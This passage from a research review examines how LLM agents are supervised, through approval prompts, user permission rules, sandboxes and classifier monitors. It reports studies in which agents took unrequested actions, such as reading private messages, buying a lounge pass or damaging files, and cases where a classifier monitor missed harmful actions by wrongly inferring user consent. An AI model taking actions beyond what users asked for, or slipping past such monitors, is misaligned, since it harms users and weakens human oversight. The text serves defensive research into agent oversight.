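The best prompt also led people to refuse about 14 percent of harmless requests. People would probably become less suspicious if unsafe requests were rare, but they might then miss more of them. Hossain and colleagues warn that a confident but wrong summary could mislead reviewers, though they did not test this. The dialog should therefore keep the literal command below the stated effect, as Weng's does.

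### Asking less often

Most of the 15 products with runtime approval in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) ask the user to approve individual commands or calls. Devin, a coding agent, instead asks the user to approve a plan and later to review the finished change. This interrupts the user less often, but it does not guarantee that people will read the remaining prompts more carefully.

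In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying an airport lounge pass. The prompts described every action in plain language.

People who had to approve every action saw 18 prompts and blocked 59.6 percent of the unrequested actions. When a model approved routine actions and sent people the rest, they saw 10 prompts and blocked 53.9 percent. A third group first set its own rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. This group saw 10.9 prompts on average, but only 39.6 percent of the unrequested actions were stopped.

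Participants set 114 of the 140 rules to "ask", so the rules settled little in advance. Of the 148 unrequested actions that ran in this group, a person had explicitly approved 133. Some of these approvals were probably sensible. For example, all 31 people in the group who were asked about calling the airport to confirm a flight approved the call, although it was not part of the task. Yan also assigned later recruits only to this group, so the comparison was not fully random. Still, the result gives little reason to expect that cutting prompts alone will make people better at judging the rest.

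### Replacing prompts or keeping a person

A sandbox restricts which files and networks an agent can reach, so it works even if nobody reads the approval prompts. According to Anthropic, its drawback is maintenance, because somebody has to configure each new capability, and an agent that needs the network or the rest of the computer has to leave the sandbox.

Anthropic's auto mode replaces most prompts with a classifier model that decides whether to block each action. In the experiment with 1,053 testers, it blocked 937 of the dangerous commands, or 89 percent. People caught only six that it missed, so requiring approval from both would have raised the total to 943. Anthropic also found serious unrequested harm in 6.3 percent of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those with auto mode. That comparison is weaker because users who choose different modes may do different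 work.

In 80 of the 290 reports in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, the user had allowed the agent to act without asking. Reports of damage cannot show how often this goes wrong, but they do show that prompts need a replacement when they are turned off.

The argument for keeping a human reviewer is that the classifier makes mistakes. In an earlier test on 52 real actions that went beyond what users had wanted, it missed 17 percent. In most of those cases, it recognized the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. A request to "clean up the PR", for instance, does not clearly permit the agent to overwrite the project's history. The classifier has to infer what the user meant, which the user already knows. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

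Hossain and colleagues suggest that software block clear violations and send uncertain cases to a person, with a note of what evidence is missing. In 120 runs with one agent, their monitor reduced completed unsafe actions from 52 to 6, while the number of harmless tasks the agent finished fell from 104 to 100. But uncertainty alone is a poor reason to interrupt someone if the checker is uncertain about nearly everything. Weng's analyzer, for example, marked 87.0 percent of normal commands uninspectable.

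The possible consequences of an action are a better guide to when an agent should ask for approval. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 76.6 percent said they looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 65 percent wanted agents to check with them before changing critical, production or security-sensitive code, and 57 percent wanted to be asked when instructions were ambiguous. Prompts for these decisions should look different from routine notices, so that users who have learned to dismiss the notices have a reason to stop.
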